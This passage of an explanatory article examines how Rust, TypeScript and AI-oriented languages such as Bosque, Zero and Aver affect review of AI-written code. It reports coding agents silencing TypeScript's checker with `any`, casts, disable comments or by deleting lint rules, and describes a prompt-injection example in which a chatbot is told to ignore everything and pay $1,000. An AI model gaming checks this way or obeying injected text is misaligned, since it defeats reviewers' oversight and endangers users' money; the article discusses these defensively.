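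Vander Stoep calls this a near miss because the flaw never reached a public release. The public record is less clear, since OSV lists Android 16 as affected, with a fix dated August 2025. SecurityWeek reported it that month as one of the most serious flaws in Android's regular security update. Vander Stoep says Google gave the flaw an official number so that the fix would get priority and people could track it. The fix's title links it to the release for the second quarter of 2025, which fits his account but does not prove it.

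The number of known flaws has also grown. NVD published the Binder race in December 2025, a month after Vander Stoep's article, and the crash log in its entry comes from an Android 16 kernel. It's FOSS, a Linux news site, says the bug could only cause crashes, whereas OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) scores it 7.8 out of 10 and assumes that an attacker could also read and alter data. The maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman announced the bug together with more than 150 vulnerabilities in the kernel's C code. Another Binder flaw followed in 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43434* describes a missing ownership check that could let a local attacker write to memory meant to be read-only. With the near miss, that makes three flaws in about 5 million lines of Rust, a density still roughly 1,700 times lower than that of C and C++. This figure is approximate because Google's line count may leave out the kernel.

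About 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines, is inside `unsafe` blocks. If those lines were as faulty as C and C++, they would contain about 200 memory safety vulnerabilities, but developers had found one. Vander Stoep offers three likely reasons: most checks still run inside the blocks, programmers wrap the blocks in small safe interfaces that a reader can check on their own, and reviewers look at them harder. That extra scrutiny depends on the blocks staying rare, so a team would lose it by letting agents fill a program with `unsafe`.

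A third Binder bug from 2026 was harmless. The Rust version of the driver copied a convention from the C version that gave the number zero a special meaning, but zero could also be a genuine length. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-23194* reports that an empty list at the end of a message therefore made the driver try to write eight bytes outside its memory. A check blocked the write and returned an error. The developer then replaced the special number with an enum, a type that gives each case its own name, so that later readers would not need to know the convention.

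### New code in Rust, old code left in place

Android's developers did not rewrite the system. Around 2019 they began to write new code in memory-safe languages, and they left most of the existing C and C++ alone except for repairs. Google's argument for this depends on an observation about age. People find and fix vulnerabilities over time, so the number left in a piece of code falls by a steady proportion each year:

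*density after t years = initial density × e^(−t/λ)*

Here λ is the average time a vulnerability survives. Google uses 2.5 years for its own projects. After five years, the vulnerability density falls to e^(−2), or about 14%, of its original value, so the code is 7.4 times safer than new code in the same language. With the longer lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues found in open-source projects in 2022, the factor is 3.4. Either way, rewriting the oldest code first would concentrate effort on the code with the fewest remaining flaws.

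Google simulated a codebase that doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to switch its new code to safe languages. Memory safety vulnerabilities fell sharply even though the amount of unsafe code was still growing, because most of that code was getting older. Android followed a similar path, from 223 memory safety vulnerabilities in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over the same years, then to below 20% in 2025.

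Rust is not the only cause of the improvement, since Java and Kotlin also count as memory-safe languages and Google was making its C and C++ safer at the same time. The age argument relies on known flaws, and old code may look safer partly because fewer people examine it. Better tools for finding flaws could reveal more of them in old code.

Any review time that Rust saves begins with the first new change, however much C++ remains, because reviewers read changes rather than the whole codebase. Google does not discuss this advantage of its policy of writing new code in Rust. A full rewrite would at first increase the review load, because the same reviewers would have to read millions of lines. Agents strengthen the argument for the policy when they write new components, but weaken it when they edit old C++, because vulnerabilities are concentrated in recently modified code as well as in new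 code.

The policy creates extra work for Google. Calls from Rust into C++ need either `unsafe` blocks or tools that generate a safe connection. Google has built such tools and gave the Rust Foundation $1 million in 2024 to improve them. It also has to train developers and keep reviewers who understand both languages, probably for decades. Google has not published what it spends on this work, so nobody outside the company can compare that spending with the time saved in review.

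Google's security blog published no newer review figures between November 2025 and late April 2026. Its only post about Rust in 2026 by then, *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband*, describes the same policy in the Pixel 10's modem. Engineers added a Rust component that reads internet address lookups and, as TechSpot notes, did not try to rewrite decades of modem code. It is also unclear whether the decline in memory safety flaws has continued. Android's November 2026 update fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*), but the total does not show how many involved memory safety or which languages the affected code was written in.

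The case for leaving old code alone also depends on how much work it takes to rewrite, and AI may reduce that work. Google's security team has used AI to translate giflib, a C library for reading images, into Rust, although InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the translation still needed human oversight.

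## TypeScript and what type checking does for AI-written code

For teams already using memory-safe languages, such as JavaScript and Python, a stricter language mostly means one with more type checking. TypeScript is the most widely used example, and developers could move to it without rewriting their programs. Its checker catches a modest share of mistakes, and coding agents can fix many of their own errors when a tool reports them. But agents switch off TypeScript's checks more often than people do, and none of the studies below measured whether types save reviewers any effort.

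### Adding types one file at a time

JavaScript and Python are dynamically typed, so a type error normally shows up only when the program runs. Java and Rust have static typing, which means a compiler checks the types beforehand. Gradual typing allows both in one program by checking only the parts that have types.

Microsoft released TypeScript in 2012. Its lead architect, Anders Hejlsberg, wanted to help teams whose JavaScript programs had grown to millions of lines and become too complex to reason about, according to GitHub's *TypeScript's rise in the AI era*. He remembers thinking that perhaps a quarter of JavaScript developers would be interested.

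TypeScript includes all of JavaScript's syntax, so a team can convert one file at a time. In plain JavaScript, the function that retries a failed upload looks like this:

```js
function retryUpload(upload, waitSeconds) {
  setTimeout(upload, waitSeconds);
}
```

A developer can rename the file from `upload.js` to `upload.ts` and change nothing else. Under loose settings, the checker gives both parameters the type `any` and accepts the code. If she then writes `waitSeconds: number`, the checker rejects every call in checked files that passes text instead of a number. The other files can stay in JavaScript and still use the function.

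The compiler strips out the types and produces ordinary JavaScript, so browsers can run the result unchanged. If an outside package has no types, anyone can describe them in a separate declaration file, and volunteers have done this for thousands of packages. All this made TypeScript much easier to adopt than Rust. A Rust component inside a C++ system needs connecting code and reviewers who know both languages, whereas a JavaScript developer can read most TypeScript on the first day.

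The drawback is that TypeScript's compiler, unlike Rust's, adds no checks to the running program, so nothing enforces the types at runtime. If a developer declares that a server will send a number and the server sends text, the program uses the text anyway.

### How TypeScript became the most used language on GitHub

TypeScript passed Python and JavaScript in August 2025 to become the language with the most contributors on GitHub, according to GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2025). It had about 2.6 million contributors, some 42,000 more than Python. But it ranked third by number of new projects, with 5.4 million in a year, while JavaScript and Python each had more than 9 million.

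| Language | Type checking | Growth in contributors, August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | Gradual | 67% |
| Python | Optional, through separate tools | 49% |
| JavaScript | None built in | 25% |
| C# | Static | 22% |
| Java | Static | 21% |

GitHub believes AI is part of the reason developers are moving to typed languages. Its article *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* argues that types become more valuable as AI produces more code that nobody on the team wrote, because they expose mismatches between what one part of a program supplies and what another expects. GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built* adds that a team introducing AI into a JavaScript codebase may gain more from adding types than from switching to another model.

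The ranking can't establish this. GitHub itself describes the link between AI and language choice as a correlation, and it names another cause. Nearly every major frontend framework (the ready-made structure on which developers build a website) now sets up new projects in TypeScript by default, whether or not AI writes any of the code.

The growth rates don't fit a general preference for types very well either. Python grew more than twice as fast as Java and C#, whose compilers have always checked types. Python's popularity for AI projects obviously helps explain its growth, but there are also specific reasons for each of the other languages' growth rates, and the rates alone can't separate the effects of these reasons from a preference for types.

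Coding agents came too late to explain much of the change. GitHub's own agent opened just over a million pull requests between May and September 2025, or roughly 200,000 a month, while developers were merging about 43 million a month. Other companies' agents opened others, but the surge came later. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents started more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% that March. AI assistants that suggest code, however, were already common in 2025 and may well have nudged people toward TypeScript. GitHub also has a commercial interest in the argument, since it sells Copilot and belongs to Microsoft, which develops TypeScript.

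### What types did for human programmers

Researchers tested the benefits of types long before AI wrote much code. In 2010, the computer scientist Stefan Hanenberg had 49 people spend 27 hours each writing a parser, a program that works out the structure of a text. Some used a language with static types, and others used the same language without them. The types made no clear difference to how long the work took.

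Types helped more when people worked with code they had not written. *An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability* (Hanenberg et al., 2014) found that types helped programmers use unfamiliar, undocumented classes and fix type errors, but did not help them fix logic errors. In a 2015 experiment by Fischer and Hanenberg, programmers using an unfamiliar library finished considerably faster in TypeScript than in JavaScript. These results are encouraging for code review, since reviewers also spend most of their time on code they did not write. But the participants were writing and repairing programs, not judging proposed changes.

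For *To Type or Not to Type* (2017), Gao, Bird and Barr collected 400 bugs that developers had fixed in public JavaScript projects on GitHub. For each bug, they went back to the code just before the fix, added types around the fault by hand and ran a type checker. TypeScript and Flow, a similar tool from Facebook, would each have reported 15% of the bugs.

This figure probably understates how many mistakes a checker catches, because every bug in the sample had already reached the public code, and developers had presumably fixed many type errors before that. It is still useful for thinking about review, since some of those projects must have reviewed their changes, and the bugs got through anyway. But a checker would have missed the remaining 85%, and the people adding the types already knew where the bug was.

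The largest early study, by Ray and colleagues (2014), counted commits whose messages contained words such as "bug" or "fix" in 729 GitHub projects across 17 languages. Projects in statically typed languages had somewhat fewer such commits than projects in dynamically typed ones, after adjustments for size, age and number of developers.

Berger and colleagues (2019) then tried to reproduce the result and found serious errors in the data. TypeScript was one of the worst cases. The original study had identified it by the file extension `.ts`, which some programs also use for translation files, so it counted commits from as early as 2003 as TypeScript, nine years before the language existed. About a third of the commits labelled as bug fixes were not bug fixes. After Berger's team corrected the analysis, only four languages still had a statistically significant link to defects, and the effects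 were tiny.

Bogner and Merkel (2022) later compared about 600 JavaScript and TypeScript applications. The TypeScript programs were tidier and easier to understand by automatic measures, but a larger share of their commits were bug fixes, about 21% against 13%. That could mean that TypeScript programs have more bugs, that teams choose TypeScript for harder projects, or that teams using TypeScript write more careful commit messages. Controlled experiments avoid this problem, and they support the fairly narrow claim that types help people work with unfamiliar code and fix one class of error.

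### What agents do with a checker's errors

An agent can run a checker, read the error and try again before anyone sees the code. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi tested a simple version of this loop by giving 16 language models 699 programming tasks in C. Each model first had one attempt at each task. In a separate run, it had up to five attempts and received the compiler's error messages after each failure. The share of programs that compiled rose by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model.

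The study provides much less evidence about whether the programs worked, because Kjellberg and colleagues did not test what they did. They compared the programs with reference solutions by similarity of text and meaning, and the scores barely changed when the models had a compiler. An agent that must satisfy a compiler will usually produce code that compiles, which spares a reviewer the most basic faults, but the program could still perform the wrong task.

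GitHub also cites a 2025 study in which 94% of the compilation errors in AI-generated code were type errors, and jokes about how pleasant life would be if 94% of failures went away. But the figure covers only compilation errors, and programs that compile can still do the wrong thing. Suppose that 100 faulty programs include 20 that do not compile and 80 that compile but do the wrong thing. If each program has one fault, type errors account for about 19 of the 100 faults.

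Evidence from a working codebase comes from Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*. One developer at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics company, worked for 28 days with Claude Opus and then for 28 days with GLM, a weaker model that ran on the company's own hardware. The codebase had web interfaces in TypeScript and server programs in Python. The researchers counted the commits whose messages suggested a repair:

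| Model | Repairs in TypeScript | Repairs in Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 20 of 48 commits (41.7%) | 46 of 95 commits (48.4%) |
| GLM | 50 of 79 commits (63.3%) | 198 of 228 commits (86.8%) |

Python needed more repairs than TypeScript with both models. Peng and colleagues suggest that TypeScript's checker exposed errors while the agent was still working, before they needed separate repair commits. They also say that neither gap is statistically significant on its own. That is right for Claude Opus, but the GLM gap of 23.5 points is clearly significant under a standard test for comparing two proportions. However, the test assumes that the commits are independent, and they were not, since one run under GLM consisted of 58 repairs in a row.

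Even if the gap is real, types may not have caused it. The two languages were used for different jobs, and a mistake in a server program may take more attempts to fix than one in a web page. The team also ran mypy, a strict type checker, on the Python before code could leave a developer's machine, so the study compares two type-checked languages. It covers only one developer, who was also the study's first author.

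With GLM, 20 of the 275 repair commits fixed syntax or type errors and 196 fixed faulty logic. With Claude Opus, only 2 of 113 fixed syntax or type errors. The agents had already corrected the errors their tools reported, so these counts don't show how many the checkers caught. They do suggest that a reviewer of code from a strong model will find few type errors, and that most of the remaining work concerns what the program is supposed to do.

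### What a stricter language costs in tokens

Each correction takes computing time, which AI companies charge for by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. An agent uses tokens to reason as well as to write code. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) measured how many tokens an agent needs in different programming languages. "Tokenmaxxing" is when employees waste tokens on purpose to meet a company's targets for AI use, which the researchers advise against.

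They ran five models on 100 problems from programming contests in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, a strict language with a small following, for a total of 2,000 sessions. The agents could see all the tests and had up to 40 turns and ten minutes per problem. The language made little difference to how many problems most models solved, although Google's Gemma did much worse in OCaml. The number of tokens varied far more. For the same problem, OCaml took between 1.28 and 1.69 times as many output tokens as Python, depending on the model. For the three models with openly available weights, the ratios to Python were:

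| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.85 (not significant) | 1.07 (not significant) | 1.44 |
| Qwen | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| GLM | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 |

Strict checking is one possible reason, and another is that models have seen much less OCaml. A large public collection of training code contains around 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java, 12 of Rust and even less OCaml. Java helps to separate the two explanations because it is statically typed and also very common. It cost less than OCaml with all three models, so unfamiliarity probably accounts for much of OCaml's extra cost. But Java still cost significantly more than Python with two of them, so familiarity doesn't explain all of the differences between languages.

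Gemma's failures in OCaml show how an agent wastes tokens in a language it is less proficient in. Of its failed attempts, 92% did not compile, and it often never got to test whether its method was right. On one problem it got stuck 14 times, resubmitting old code word for word, until it identified the type error. The same method then passed every test. Qwen sometimes avoided the difficulty by solving the problem in Python first and translating the answer.

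Wu and colleagues did not test TypeScript. Models are trained on a lot of it, so its penalty is probably closer to Java's than to OCaml's. Contest problems are also small and self-contained, whereas in a large program an agent might be able to read the types of existing functions instead of their code.

The Pegatron figures give a rough idea of whether a penalty of this size would matter. Claude Opus cost the company about $36 per commit, mostly for rereading earlier parts of the session, with only about $2 going to output. If a stricter language raised output by 69%, the worst case in Wu's experiment, and nothing else changed, it would add $1.40 per commit. That equals less than two and a half minutes of the developer's time at the study's rate of $35 an hour. If the extra attempts raised the whole bill by 69%, the increase would be nearly $25, or 42 minutes. Slightly quicker review would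 easily make up for the first increase but might not make up for the second.

### How often agents switch the checks off

In TypeScript, an agent can make a type error disappear without fixing it by declaring the value as `any`. Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, looked for this in GitHub pull requests downloaded in October 2025. They used text searches and then an AI model to pick out changes that involved types, which left 545 pull requests by agents and 269 by people.

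The agents' pull requests added `any` 2.16 times on average, and the human ones 0.24 times, a ninefold difference.

The ninefold figure compares averages per pull request, so longer pull requests will tend to raise it. It doesn't mean that nine times as many agent pull requests contained an `any`. The paper's effect size of 0.32 implies a standard deviation of about 6, which is large compared with an average of 2, so a fairly small number of pull requests with many `any` types probably accounts for much of the gap. Agents also removed some `any` types. Cursor added about 2.5 for each one it removed, while Copilot removed more than it added.

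Agents also used other ways of bypassing the type checker more often than people did. One is the non-null assertion, an exclamation mark that tells the compiler to assume a value is not missing. Agents' pull requests averaged 5.5 to 6.7 different advanced type features, depending on the agent, compared with 2.7 for people. Some of these features make code safer, but a reviewer has to know what each one does.

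Lee and colleagues were surprised that projects nevertheless accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and only 25.3% of the human ones, a rate 1.8 times as high. They suggest that projects may be building up technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later work harder. But the rejection rates in the same paper point the other way:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 45.8% | 25.3% |
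| Rejected | 42.6% | 2.6% |
| Neither | 11.6% | 72.1% |
| Accepted, as a share of those decided | 52% | 91% |

Nearly three-quarters of the human pull requests were neither accepted nor rejected, presumably because they were still open when the data were collected. Among the pull requests that projects had decided on, humans had a far higher acceptance rate than agents. The 1.8 figure therefore reflects how quickly projects dealt with the two groups more than which code reviewers preferred. It also doesn't show that reviewers overlooked `any`, because that would require comparing similar pull requests with and without it.

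The agents in this study are also more than a year old. Newer models may use `any` less because they are better at finding the right type, or they may still use it as often because it gets code past the compiler. The study does not show what happens when a developer tells the agent not to use `any`.

### What `any` costs a reviewer

A type in one file saves a reviewer from opening another. If `retryUpload` declares that it takes a number, she can assume that every caller passes one. This is especially useful with agents, because according to Rojas, 87% of the pull requests they start change more than one file, compared with 79% of the others. But the assumption fails if a value of type `any` reaches the function:

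```ts
const settings = JSON.parse(text);
retryUpload(sendFile, settings.waitSecond);
```

The first line reads the app's settings from text. The second misspells the setting `waitSeconds`, but TypeScript accepts it. The text's contents aren't known until the program runs, so `JSON.parse` returns a value of type `any`, and the checker allows any property name on such a value. When the program runs, the misspelled setting is missing, the timer treats it as zero, and the app retries immediately.

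The word `any` doesn't appear in these lines, so a reviewer can't find the gap by searching, as she could with Rust's `unsafe`. To be sure that `waitSeconds` is a number, she has to trace each value back to its source, as she would in plain JavaScript. She also has to read the type annotations and decide whether to believe them. A program with many escape hatches can therefore take longer to review than one with no types, particularly if the reviewer trusts the annotations at first and then has to go back and recheck the values.

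How often this happens is unknown. None of the studies described here measured the time or effort reviewers spent on typed and untyped code. Lee and colleagues recorded whether projects accepted a change, and Wu and colleagues counted the agents' tokens. Peng and colleagues included review in their cost estimates, but they assumed 15 minutes for every repair in either language. Hanenberg's experiments come closest, because they timed people working with unfamiliar code. Android's review times concern C++ and Rust, where most of the difference may come from memory safety. Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by writing the same changes in JavaScript and TypeScript, planting the same faults in both, assigning the changes to reviewers at random, and recording how long the reviewers took and which faults they missed.

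### Lint rules that ban escape hatches

A team can make `any` harder to use without changing the language. TypeScript's strict settings reject a parameter whose type the checker can't work out, instead of treating it as `any`. The `no-explicit-any` rule in typescript-eslint, a popular set of lint rules, reports every `any` an author writes. That rule would not catch the misspelt setting, but `no-unsafe-argument` would, because it reports when code passes a value of type `any` to a function that expects a more specific type.

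The usual replacement is `unknown`, which also accepts every value but lets the code do almost nothing with it until the code has checked what it is. If the author declares `settings` as `unknown`, the checker rejects `settings.waitSecond`. The program must first test that the settings contain that name and that its value is a number. The reviewer has to read a few more lines, but they are in one place, and the rest of the program can rely on the result.

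Rules like these suit agents. A person may resent spending ten minutes finding the right type for a value she knows is harmless, but an agent needs only a few more tokens to find it. The linter reports the problem while the agent is still working, so the agent can fix it before review. Lee and colleagues recommend stricter guidelines for reviewing agents' types, but a lint rule would catch many of the same problems without adding to reviewers' work.

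An agent under pressure to pass a check can still get around it. It can write `as unknown as number`, which forces the checker to treat a value as a number without using the forbidden word, or add a comment that turns the rule off for one line. Teams can ban many of these comments too, or require a written reason beside each one, so that reviewers can at least search for them, as they can for Rust's `unsafe`. The settings file that contains the rules also needs protection, because an agent with permission to edit it can delete them. On GitHub, a project can require approval from a named owner before anyone merges a change to that file.

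Older codebases are rarely clean enough for a complete ban on `any`. A program with 3,000 uses would fail the check on the first day. A common compromise is to record the current number of uses and have the CI pipeline reject pull requests that raise it. Reviewers then don't have to argue about old code, and the team can remove the existing `any` types a few at a time.

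## Bosque and other languages designed for AI authors and human readers

TypeScript needs `any` and other ways to bypass its type checks partly because it has to accept existing JavaScript. The designer of a new language can leave out whatever makes programs hard to read. People used to object that such languages were tedious to write, but that matters less if an AI does the writing. Several programmers have now built such languages for AI to write. Mark Marron's plan is the most ambitious, combining a language (Bosque), a checker (Sundew) and server software (Mint). In this system, short declarations contain much of what a reviewer would otherwise have to work out, but nobody has measured whether this makes review faster.

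### What Bosque leaves out

*Toward Programming Languages for Reasoning* (Marron, 2024) lists seven sources of complexity in ordinary languages that make programs hard for people, AI models and automated checkers to understand. They include loops, data that can change after it is created, and behaviour that the program's text doesn't show. Bosque removes or restricts all seven.

The following TypeScript should check that every waiting time in a list is above zero:

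```ts
let allPositive = true;
for (let i = 1; i < waits.length; i++) {
  if (waits[i] <= 0) allPositive = false;
}
```

A loop that starts at position 1 skips the first item in a list, because positions start at 0. A reviewer has to check where the loop starts, where it ends and what it does each time. Bosque has no loops over collections, so the author would write `waits.allOf(pred(w) => w > 0i)`, which checks that every value in `waits` is greater than 0. This code has no counter to get wrong, and its purpose is clear from the name `allOf`.

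TypeScript has almost the same operation, `every`, and a team can ban loops with a lint rule. But a lint rule can't easily add Bosque's guarantee that values never change. In the C++ example with the growing vector, a reviewer had to ask what else referred to the old memory. In Bosque, she can read a call without wondering whether it altered a list that another function is using.

Bosque's types can describe text as well as units. An author can declare a `ZipCode` type with a pattern that every US postal code must match. The checker then rejects ordinary text where the program needs a `ZipCode`, so the reviewer doesn't have to trace the text back to see whether anyone validated it.

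Authors can also give a type an invariant, a condition that all its values must satisfy. Marron's example is a temperature range whose low end can't exceed its high end. The upload app could have a `RetryPolicy` type whose first wait can't exceed its longest wait. Bosque checks the rule whenever the program creates or updates such a value, so the reviewer reads it once instead of looking for the same check in every function. Authors can mark an invariant `test` to limit a slow check to test builds, but reviewers should notice if an agent does this to a rule that the released program needs.

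### A payment with a spending limit

The main example in Marron's 2026 paper is a script of the kind an agent might write. It reads a message about a restaurant bill, works out half and pays a friend. A declaration sets the rules for the payment. In simplified form, it is:

```text
api transfer(amount: USD, from: Account, to: Account)
  env = { PAYMENT_LIMIT: USD, PAYMENT_AUTHORIZATION: OAUTH_TOKEN }
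  permissions = { the account of "from" }
  requires amount > 0.0<USD>;
  requires amount <= env.PAYMENT_LIMIT
        || $events.contains(Approve(to, amount));
```

The `env` line lists what the payment needs from its surroundings, here the spending limit and a secret token that authorises payments. The `permissions` line lists what it may access. Each `requires` line is a precondition, which must be true before the payment can start. The last one requires that the amount be within the limit or that the user have approved this payee and this amount. The approval must appear in `$events`, a log that the system keeps and that neither developers nor agents can alter.

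The script first asks a chatbot for half of the bill and requires the answer to be a dollar amount or nothing. If Tom's message says that lunch was $45.50, the chatbot should return $22.75. If the limit is $100, both preconditions hold and Tom gets his money.

Marron also imagines Tom jokingly adding an instruction to ignore everything else and pay him $1,000. The chatbot may obey, but it can't reveal the payment token, because the script gave it an empty environment. The $1,000 passes the type check and the first precondition, because it is a valid dollar amount above zero. It fails the second precondition, because it exceeds the limit and the log contains no approval, so the program stops before any money moves.

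Here a reviewer reads two preconditions that apply to every script that makes a payment. In an ordinary codebase, she would have to search for the check on the limit, which might be in the script, in the payment function or missing.

She still has to read them critically. The second checks only whether the log contains a matching approval, and nothing in the declaration marks an approval as used, so if the user approves one payment of $1,000 to Tom, a second identical payment may pass too. Ten payments of $100 would need no approval, because the limit applies to each payment separately. And if Tom's message got the chatbot to answer $90, every check would succeed. The declaration makes the first two problems much easier to find, since they are in a single rule, but a person still has to think of them.

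The `permissions` line unintentionally illustrates the same point. In Marron's code, it covers the payer's account. But he writes that it covers only the payee's, so that the task can't move the payer's money, even though that is the purpose of a transfer. A careful reader can spot the mismatch in a minute, but no tool would have found it.

### What Sundew and Mint check

Before a program runs, Sundew checks whether any of its preconditions could fail. It translates the code into a logical formula and passes the formula to an SMT solver, which searches for values that make it true. For the payment, the solver searches for an amount that exceeds the limit without a matching approval. Such an amount exists because the chatbot might return any amount, so Sundew reports which precondition can fail. The agent can then add a step that asks the user to approve any payment above the limit. With that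 step, every route to the payment satisfies the rule, and the solver finds no counterexample.

To check a loop for all inputs, a tool usually needs a statement that stays true after every iteration, and no method can always find one automatically. Bosque mostly avoids this problem by replacing loops with collection operations. Sundew can then check simple numeric code for every possible input, but it checks text and lists only up to a limited size. For those, a clean result rules out only small counterexamples, so it is weaker than a full formal proof.

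The evidence that this works is thin. In the 2026 paper's only measurement, Sundew took 7 milliseconds to show that a function a few lines long always returns a number between −1 and 1. Marron had earlier tried a similar checker on a Bosque translation of a roughly 2,000-line sample trading program published by the bank Morgan Stanley. The checker gave an answer for each possible error in under 0.2 seconds and found a real fault, in which an order for −1 items increased the available stock instead of reducing it.

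That result is encouraging, because a reviewer could easily miss a negative order. But the checker found the fault only because somebody had specified that accepting an order must reduce the stock. Neither paper reports a test on a large program. The earlier one also reports that AI models wrote better code when given Bosque's conditions and examples, but it calls the evaluation preliminary and gives no figures.

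Mint runs the finished programs. It checks the preconditions again during execution, stops a task that violates one and can undo the task's changes. It also blocks access to anything outside the declared permissions, so a reviewer can rely on the declaration instead of searching the implementation for hidden network calls. Agents can ask a Mint server which operations it offers and under what conditions, instead of guessing. Marron has published experimental versions of the whole system and is still making them ready for production.

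### Zero, Aver and the types a reviewer can't see

Vercel Labs, the experimental arm of the web-hosting company Vercel, introduced Zero in May 2026. The language makes a function's access to the outside world visible in a similar way. According to InfoQ's *Vercel Labs Ships Zero* (2026), any function that uses the network, the file system or the screen must accept a value of type `World`. If a function that calculates waiting times doesn't have `World` in its first line, a reviewer knows it can't send data anywhere.

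Other parts of Zero are for agents. The compiler reports errors as structured data, with a fixed code for each kind of error and a suggested type of repair. Since version 0.3.0, the program has been a binary graph, a database of functions, types and the connections between them. Agents edit the graph with commands, and people read text that the tools generate from it. Vercel Labs' *zerolang*, the project's own description, lists human review of this text "when useful" as the last step of the process. A reviewer therefore depends on the text matching the graph. Zero has a command that checks this, which a team can add to its CI pipeline.

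Szymon Teżewski, who writes as jasisz, began Aver on the assumption that AI will soon write all code. Its functions list the outside operations they use, such as `Http.get` for fetching a web page, and so must every function that calls them. Aver also requires examples next to most functions that have no outside effects. For a function that calculates the wait before each retry, they might be:

```text
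verify nextWait
    nextWait(1) => 30
    nextWait(2) => 60
```

The tools run these examples as tests, and a missing `verify` block counts as an error. A reviewer can see what the function does before reading how it works, and object if the numbers are wrong. In the Aver documentation, for example, a sample payment function refuses to charge zero, but one of the listed examples shows a charge of −1 succeeding. The test passes because the code matches the example. Sundew could find a similar fault automatically if somebody had written a general rule, but with Aver a reviewer has to notice it in the example.

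Aver's other addition is the `decision` block, which records a design choice, its date, the reasons and the rejected alternatives. A new reviewer could learn from it that a choice was made because of an outage last year, which types can't express. But the tools can't check whether the reasons are true, and an agent could easily write a convincing justification for a choice it never weighed.

Teżewski says that Aver is definitely easy to read and that he doesn't really know why. The documentation has since moved away from that aim and now says that "readability comes second" to certificates, which are machine-checkable proofs about the finished program.

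The programmer Armin Ronacher objects more specifically to type inference, a feature of many existing languages in which the compiler works out a type so that the author doesn't have to write it. Ronacher (2026) argues in *A Language For Agents* that designers accepted leaving types out because typing code was laborious, and that this now makes review harder. An editor can show the missing type when a developer points at a variable, but someone reading a pull request usually has only the text. The line `const settings = JSON.parse(text)` from the TypeScript example hides an `any` in this way.

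This is a good argument for writing more types, but a weaker one for a new language. A TypeScript team can already set a linter to require an explicit return type on every function. Ronacher also suggests that functions should declare when they need things such as the current time or random numbers, with the formatter adding the declarations automatically. That would be harder to add to TypeScript, and it could make pull requests longer, since one new use of the clock would change the first line of every function that calls that code, directly or indirectly.

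### Which features help a reader

Some features of these languages save tokens but don't help a reviewer, though designers often say that their languages suit people and agents equally. The clearest case is *ALM*, a tiny project by a programmer who goes by yonifra. It replaces keywords such as `if` and `for` with single characters to reduce the computing an AI model has to do, and people see only a configuration file.

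Bosque's data format also has a short form, which leaves out the field labels. In an order written this way, the reader has to remember whether a number is a customer's tax number or something else. A program can send data in the short form and show people the labelled one, so the short form does no harm as long as nobody has to review it.

| Feature | Language | What a reviewer gains |
|---|---|---|
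| Preconditions and invariants | Bosque | Rules in one place instead of in every function |
| Outside effects in the first line | Zero, Aver | Can rule out hidden network or file access |
| Required examples | Aver | Can see behaviour without reading the body |
| Recorded decisions | Aver | Learns the reasons, if they are true |
| Errors as structured data | Zero | Little, except that agents may fix more before review |
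| Binary graph as the program | Zero | Nothing directly, and must trust the generated text |
| Data without labels | Bosque | Nothing |
| Single-character keywords | ALM | Nothing |

The features that help reviewers tend to make programs longer. Ronacher accepts this and thinks extra code may be worthwhile if it removes ambiguity. The extra code is probably worthwhile for a spending limit, but for a function that adds two numbers, a description, a list of effects and a set of examples could take longer to read than the code.

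### The case for a plain existing language

Google's Go team thinks Go is already the right language for reviewing AI's work. In *Why Go is an Ideal Language for AI-Assisted Software Engineering*, Balahan and Seroter (2026) agree that checking code has replaced writing it as the bottleneck, and they argue that Go's uniformity makes checking easier. Go deliberately offers few ways to express the same thing, and a standard formatter lays out every program the same way. Reviewers don't have to decipher each author's style, so they should notice real faults sooner. Go also comes with testing and security tools, and code from 15 years ago still compiles.

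A product manager for Go and a Google Cloud evangelist wrote the article, which doesn't measure code review. There is some support for its claim that code that is clear for people is also clear for AI. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Hagatulah and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models restructured 5,000 Python files more safely when the code scored well on a measure of human readability. Two of the four researchers work for CodeScene, the company behind that measure. The study also compared only Python files, so it can't show that Go is clearer than Python or Bosque.

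Go is simple, but it still leaves some work to the reader. Its standard library has a type for lengths of time, but the call `time.AfterFunc(30, sendFile)` compiles and runs `sendFile` after 30 nanoseconds, because Go converts the bare number automatically. Bosque makes the author write the type next to the number, as in `0.0<USD>`. The first line of a Go function also doesn't show whether the function uses the network. One advantage of Go is that companies can hire people who already know it.

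Mark Seemann, a programmer and author, would base the choice of language on whether anyone will read the code. In Seemann (2026), *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?*, he says people who intend to review the code can reasonably choose a language they know. If nobody will read it, he wants as many automatic safeguards as possible, ideally in a new language made for AI, even if people would find it inconvenient. He expects JavaScript or Python will probably win anyway.

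Seemann's advice is a problem for Bosque, which is supposed to help people who do read the code. Until they learned Bosque, they would be better off with a language they already know. Marron has tried to make Bosque easier to learn. Developers he interviewed strongly preferred ordinary blocks of code and variables they could reassign, so he made Bosque look much like TypeScript. The compiler converts the code to a stricter form internally.

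### Models have seen little code in a new language

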